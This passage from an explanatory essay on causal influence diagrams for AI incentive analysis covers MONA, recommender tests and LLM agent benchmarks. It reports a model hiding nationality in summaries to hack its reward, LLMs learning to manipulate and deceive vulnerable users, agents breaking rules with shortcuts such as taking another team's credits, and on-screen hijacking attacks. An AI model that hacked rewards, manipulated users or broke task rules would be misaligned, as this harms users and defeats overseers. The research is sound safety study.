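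They then based approval on an outcome instead of the monitor's judgment. A frozen copy of a decision-making model read each summary, and approval depended on whether the copy's decision was correct. The theorem still applies to this version, because the system being trained gains nothing from its own later decisions. But the reward hack came back through the approval node. The system learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy used that information.

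The last audit question distinguishes the two versions. If nationality stopped predicting the correct decision, the monitor would penalise the same summaries as before, but approval based on the frozen model's decisions would change. The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, in tasks with only two steps, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems. The monitor may also have done little to make the ordinary model hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it, probably because it was already reluctant to mention it.

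It is harder to say how much approval may depend on past outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. In the last, they let the system finish, observe the reward and repeat the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between. Its traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it, even though nobody had observed the outcome.

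Human overseers also learn from experience which actions tend to work. Their approval would have been different if the world had been different, so almost any version of MONA violates Kenton and colleagues' condition. But an overseer who approves only plans they understand is safer than one who relays a market's forecast. For MONA, it is therefore more useful to ask what kind of information reaches the approval function than whether any does.

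Farquhar and colleagues claim less than a reader might infer from the theorem. They say that MONA removes the incentive that training creates for multi-step hacks, but doesn't guarantee that a system won't attempt them for other reasons. As the theorem states, MONA also leaves the incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

### Conclusions and the readings they need

| Conclusion | Reading it needs | Verdict |
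|---|---|---|
| The redesigned recommender has no instrumental control incentive on users' opinions | Predicted clicks don't take influenced opinions as an input | Holds for both predictors |
| The recommender doesn't adapt to how posts change opinions | In addition, the prediction rule doesn't depend on how posts change opinions | Holds for the opinion-fixed predictor, fails for the fitted one |
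| Users' opinions are safe from the recommender | In addition, side effects on opinions are unlikely to be bad | Doesn't follow from the diagram |
| The actor-critic robot has no incentive to influence its reward | The actor's behaviour is fixed | Fails, because the actor adapts to the critic |
| An accurate grade predictor has no need to respond to gender | Gender affects neither grades nor choice of school, and predictions don't affect whose grades count | Holds for the hypothetical cohort, but a trained model may still use gender |
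| Withholding the high school removes the response incentive on race | No other input depends on race | Holds until somebody adds such an input |
| Freezing the reward function removes the incentive to tamper with it | The reward function can't influence the rest of the world | Plausible for an isolated program, doubtful for a person |
| A robot with a frozen reward function won't exploit its owners' mistakes | In addition, nobody fitted the function to ratings that contain those mistakes | Doesn't follow from the diagram |
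| A MONA system has no control incentive on later states and rewards | Each action is rewarded only through its immediate results and the overseer's approval | Holds |
| MONA training doesn't encourage multi-step reward hacks | In addition, approval reflects plans that the overseer understands, not outcomes or forecasts of reward | Supported in small experiments, and fails when approval depends on outcomes |

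## Testing a reading against the real system

Suppose a company says that its recommender's prediction rule doesn't depend on how posts change opinions, and an outsider wants to check this by experiment. Someone must first decide which real-world actions count as the interventions in the diagram, and could easily choose them so that no result would contradict the company's reading.

### When no result can count against a model

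Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which follow a joint normal distribution. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that nothing unobserved affects both, but he doesn't know which causes the other. Sofia says that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its old distribution. Omar makes three attempts:

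| Attempt | A afterwards | B afterwards | Sofia's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean 2, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 7 | B isn't 5, so try again |
| 2 | always 1 | always 5 | Omar also intervened on A |
| 3 | mean 0, variance 1 | always 5 | The prediction was right |

After the second attempt, Sofia tells Omar to set B to 5 without changing the distribution of A. Any action that fits this instruction gives the result she predicted, whether or not A causes B.

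Someone who thinks that B causes A could defend that view in the same way. On their graph, setting B to 5 should give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, because A has that distribution in the original data when B is 5. They would dismiss Omar's third attempt on the grounds that it also changed how A depends on B. The ice pack on the thermometer seemed to show that the room determines the reading, but someone defending the reversed arrow could likewise reply that the ice pack also changed how the room depends on the thermometer.

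Jørgensen and colleagues call a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions an interpretation. Under the rule that seems most natural, an action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes those variables depend on their parents in the intended way.
2. It leaves unchanged how every other variable depends on its parents.
3. It creates no dependencies that the graph rules out.

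They prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts for the intervention. The rule is therefore circular, and every model that fits the observational data passes every interventional test. Their proof is for causal Bayesian networks, which specify probabilities instead of functions, but they think the same considerations apply to structural causal models.

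### Four demands that lead back to the circle

One might hope to find a better rule that is still natural. Jørgensen and colleagues list four demands that seem reasonable:

- **Matching.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model gives for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **No double counting.** An action can't count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
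- **Independence from the list.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the analyst is considering.
- **No new dependencies.** An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out doesn't count as any intervention.

The impossibility result is that any rule satisfying all four conditions is the circular one. Suppose an action counts as setting B to 5. Because the action creates no new dependencies, some intervention in the model produces exactly its result, though this intervention may change every variable. If we add that intervention to the list, the action counts as the added intervention (by matching) and still counts as setting B to 5 (by independence from the list). The model must then make the same prediction for both (by no double counting). So the action's result is what the model predicted for setting B to 5, and the test could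 not have failed.

A test that can fail has to give up at least one demand. Jørgensen and colleagues work through several ways of doing so:

| Rule | Demand given up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count only interventions that cut a variable off from its parents | Matching | May reject a sensible model if some available action also changes how another variable depends on its parents |
| Count an action as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable as intended, even if it also changes others | No double counting | May reject a sensible model if some available action changes several variables |
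| As in the row above, but count only the simplest such action | Matching and no double counting | Needs a measure of simplicity from outside the model |
| Break ties by ranking the interventions on a list | Independence from the list | The verdict can change with the list |
| Allow actions that create new dependencies | No new dependencies | Can't falsify a graph that joins every pair of variables |

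The cholesterol example from earlier shows how the stricter rules work. In this version, LDL and HDL vary independently around 0, and a heart disease score averages twice the LDL minus the HDL. In the observational data, people with one more unit of total cholesterol have scores half a unit higher on average. A model with a single arrow from total cholesterol to disease therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. An action that raises only LDL by 1 also raises the total by 1, but it raises the score by 2. Under either of the first two rules in the table, this result falsifies the model. Under the circular rule, the model's defender can say that the action intervened on heart disease as well as on cholesterol.

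But a strict rule can also reject the correct model. Suppose one variable is a fair coin, and it causes a second variable that matches it 60% of the time. The only available actions act on both variables. For example, the action that sets the second variable to 1 also raises the probability that the coin is 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. The actions that set the coin leave the second variable's probability of being 1 at 0.5. Under the rule in the table's second row, these experiments falsify the model that generated the example and agree perfectly with a model whose arrow is reversed. Jørgensen and colleagues chose the actions to produce this result, and a real experimenter would have to be unlucky to have only such actions available.

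Choosing the simplest action still requires deciding what counts as simplest. For example, a room might have three squares on the left, with rewards of +1, −1 and +1. People who go left usually pick a square at random, so a model predicts a reward of +1 with probability 2/3. This prediction is right if picking at random counts as the simplest way of going left. But if the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, and the middle square is nearest, the reward is always −1 and the model is wrong.

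### Naming the actions before the test

The analyst therefore has to commit to a rule, in practice by writing down which actions will count before anyone sees the results. The analyst can then no longer add or drop actions based on whether their results match the reading, which is why the test can fail.

For the recommender, the disputed claim is that the policy doesn't adapt to how posts change opinions. Suppose researchers make users easier to persuade, the engineers refit the predictor as usual, and the system switches to polarising posts. A defender of the claim might reply, as Sofia did to Omar's second attempt, that the researchers changed the click rule as well as the users, so this wasn't an intervention on opinions alone. To prevent this reply, the researchers could specify in advance that the intervention consists of changing s, the probability that the polarising post makes a reader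 extreme, for every user, while the engineers follow their normal procedure. If the click rule then changes, the change is an effect of the intervention.

### Two simulators that differ in one number

A simulator makes this test practical. Kenton and colleagues note that their discovery method is best suited to settings where experiments are cheap, such as software simulations. The researchers build two simulators, using the click probabilities from the earlier example, and set s to 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. In each simulator, they run the company's whole procedure. They show posts to simulated users, log the clicks, obtain the predictor in the company's usual way, train the recommender and record which post it shows. The possible readings make these predictions:

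| Reading of "predicted clicks" | Post shown at s = 0.2 | Post shown at s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fitted to logged clicks | neutral | polarising |
| A rule that predicts clicks with opinion held fixed | neutral | neutral |
| A formula that nobody refits | one post | the same post |

If the two recommenders show different posts, the last two readings are wrong. If both show the neutral post, the reading with the fitted rule is wrong, provided that the test could have detected a difference. This depends on several choices:

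- **The log must contain both posts.** The researchers can ensure this by showing posts at random, but they should also repeat the test with the company's real way of collecting data, because a log with only neutral posts would keep the deployed system from adapting.
- **The values of s must lie on either side of the switching point.** The fitted rule switches posts at s = 0.4, so a comparison of 0.2 with 0.3 would produce neutral posts on every reading. Recording the predicted click rates as well as the posts helps here, since the fitted rate for the polarising post would still rise from 0.40 to 0.45.
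- **The log must be large enough.** At s = 0.2, the true click rates are 0.5 and 0.4. If the log shows each post 1,000 times, this gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so the predictor will almost always rank the posts correctly. If it shows each post only 20 times, the wrong post will come out ahead about one time in five. The researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds.

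If the posts differ, a further experiment can find the route by which the system adapts. The researchers fit the rule in one simulator and then train and run the recommender in the other:

| Rule fitted at | Recommender trained and run at | Post shown |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | s = 0.2 | neutral |
| s = 0.2 | s = 0.6 | neutral |
| s = 0.6 | s = 0.2 | polarising |
| s = 0.6 | s = 0.6 | polarising |

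As the mechanised graph of the fitted system predicts, the post depends on where the researchers fitted the prediction rule, not on the users the recommender serves. If the post had changed between the first two rows, some route to the policy would have to bypass the prediction rule, perhaps because somebody had added actual clicks to the training objective.

The test can show that the company's procedure would exploit users who are easy to persuade, but not how easily real users are persuaded. A positive result also would not show a control incentive on opinions, because neither recommender has one.

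### What it costs to test every arrow

The two-simulator test examines one suspected dependence, while the general discovery algorithm described earlier looks for all of them. A diagram with three variables, such as the mouse's, has six nodes once each variable has a mechanism, and therefore 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs to test. For each pair, the experimenters must hold the other four nodes fixed at every combination of values. Real mechanisms have many more than two possible values, but even with only two per node, the experimenters would need up to 2⁵ = 32 settings for each of the six nodes they observe, or 192 in total. With the same assumption, the recommender's five variables give ten nodes, 90 pairs and up to 5,120 settings.

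Some of these experiments take more work than others. To see how the mouse's position depends on its choice, the experimenters can impose a policy and watch. To see how the policy depends on the ice, they have to change the ice in every round and wait until learning settles. For a machine learning system, that can mean retraining for each setting.

The algorithm can stop testing a pair as soon as it finds a difference, so an arrow that exists may take few tests to find. To establish that there is no arrow, the experimenters have to run every test for that pair. This is awkward for safety analysis, which relies mostly on missing arrows.

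Kenton and colleagues point out that other discovery algorithms need fewer experiments but usually more assumptions. Engineers can use the design to rule out many pairs, then use their training runs on the components fitted to data. The two-simulator test needs only two training runs, plus repeats.

### Preference shifts in simulated users

Published experiments rarely follow this design exactly, so it helps to ask what the researchers varied and whether the system could respond. In an early example from recommender research, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw, and compared several recommenders. One used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period, and another was myopic, meaning it considered only the user's next choice.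 Their baseline was how preferences would develop under random recommendations.

The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by taking the engagement its chosen items received and subtracting the engagement the same items would have received under the baseline preferences. In the constructed example at s = 0.6, with the neutral post as the baseline, the polarising post would score 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. On their measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for these preference shifts.

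These 2022 results are evidence that a recommender's objective affects how much it changes users' preferences. But they come from comparing different recommenders with the same users, and a test of adaptation needs the same training procedure with different users. The long-term recommender might have exploited the way preferences change, and the myopic one might have changed them only as a side effect, but the comparison can't confirm either.

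To help with the two-simulator test, a team could use a network like the one Carroll and colleagues trained on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. In their simulation, its predictions were almost as good as those made with knowledge of the true dynamics. The team could use such a network in place of invented users and then alter how strongly the predicted preferences respond. But the method assumes that the team knows how preferences translate into choices. The network also has to predict reactions to sequences of posts that no earlier recommender produced. Carroll and colleagues hope it can do so if it is trained on data from many different recommenders.

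### Language models that single out vulnerable users

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. A diagram of this setup has a directed path from the model's reply through the user's beliefs to the feedback, so it admits an incentive to control those beliefs. In the experiments, the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

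A single fixed policy can produce this targeting, just as the heating controller responds to the weather. Testing whether training itself adapts to the presence of vulnerable users requires comparing training runs with and without them.

If only 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has about a two in three chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. The simulators described above would also miss some harm, because all their users are equally persuadable. An average s of 0.2 could also mean that the polarising post always persuades one user in five and never persuades the others. A recommender that can't tell these groups apart gets an average click rate of 0.40 for that post, so it shows the neutral one. A recommender that can tell them apart will show the polarising post to the persuadable users, who click on it at a rate of 0.8, and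 the neutral post to everyone else. This makes 20% of users extreme in the simulator where the test predicted no harm. The researchers should therefore vary how much s differs between users, as well as its average.

### Changing whether a shortcut is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a more recent benchmark, comes closer to testing adaptation directly. It gives language-model agents seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. The official procedure is to scale down services and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team. Each task has eight variants, and ten models ran each variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models used the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

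In the baseline variant, the rules forbade the shortcut, and the models used it in 4 of 210 runs. The other variants changed the rate as follows:

| Change | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | baseline | +6.2 |
| Rules made vague | baseline | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added | critical stakes | −0.5 |
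| Shortcut made useless | shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to adaptation. The rules permitted the shortcut in both variants, and the researchers changed only whether it helped with the task. The differences imply that the models used it in about 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in about 1 of 210 when it wasn't. Each variant is a specified change to the task, so nobody could decide after seeing the results which changes counted as interventions.

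So the agents responded without retraining to a change in what their actions would achieve. They learned about the change from the task's files and tools, much as the mouse that learns in context learned from its earlier trials.

The evidence is stronger for the group of models than for any one of them. Each model had only 21 runs per variant, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say the comparison supports a role for usefulness, but the benchmark records behaviour, not goals. They found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests. In 74 of the 83 cases they could confirm from the transcripts, the model had tried the official route first.

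They also caution that the size of the largest effect in the table is specific to these tasks. Blocking the official route raised shortcut use from 4 to 37 of 210 runs, but that variant also supplied a way around the block. In a small follow-up with the official route blocked, they ran the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcut use. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18. The reminder did not change the incentive to finish the task, so usefulness explains only part of what these models do.

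### Diagrams drawn by the agent itself

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses causal influence diagrams for a different purpose, to make LLM agents safer. A language model draws a diagram of its task from the instructions and the list of available actions. A program converts the diagram into text and adds it to the agent's prompt. The agent then has to consider the likely consequences before acting, and the model can revise the diagram after each step.

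The method made agents refuse dangerous requests more often. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agents refused 80% of high-risk tasks on a simulated phone, 54 percentage points more than with an existing safety prompt. On a benchmark of harmful code, refusals rose from 31% to 47%, and successful attacks fell from 54% to 42%. Revising the diagram was important on the phone, where risks often appeared only during the task. Without revision, agents refused 37% of the high-risk phone tasks.

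None of these measurements tests whether the diagrams are correct. An automatic checker detects structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts, and the benchmarks score refusals, attacks and completed tasks. The checker would accept the 2021 recommender diagram however the engineers had obtained the click predictor. It would also accept a diagram with a crucial arrow missing, as long as the nodes stayed connected.

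The higher refusal rates could come from the words in the diagram rather than its arrows. In one task, a user asked the agent to share the latest text message, which contained a verification code. The agent's diagram had a node called "Privacy Violation", and the agent asked for consent first. In another, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages turned out to involve planning a theft. The revised diagram contained a node description warning against this. A plain list of the same warnings might have worked as well. Researchers could test this by comparing the method with such a list, and with a diagram that has the same nodes but deliberately wrong arrows.

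Errors in the diagram may matter. On ten tasks where text on the screen tried to hijack the agent, GPT-4o resisted seven times with the diagram and once with the existing safety prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from zero to one, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at three. Hahm and colleagues report that the latter two models added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the hostile text. However, the same weakness might have caused both the bad diagrams and the bad decisions.

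The utility nodes also have a different meaning here. The prompt requires the model to include utilities for helpfulness and safety, so these nodes represent what the agent is supposed to achieve. In an incentive analysis, a utility node represents what the system's training or design optimises. A "user privacy" node drawn by an agent is therefore no evidence that its training rewarded privacy. To infer the agent's incentives, an auditor would have to draw another diagram based on how its developers trained it.
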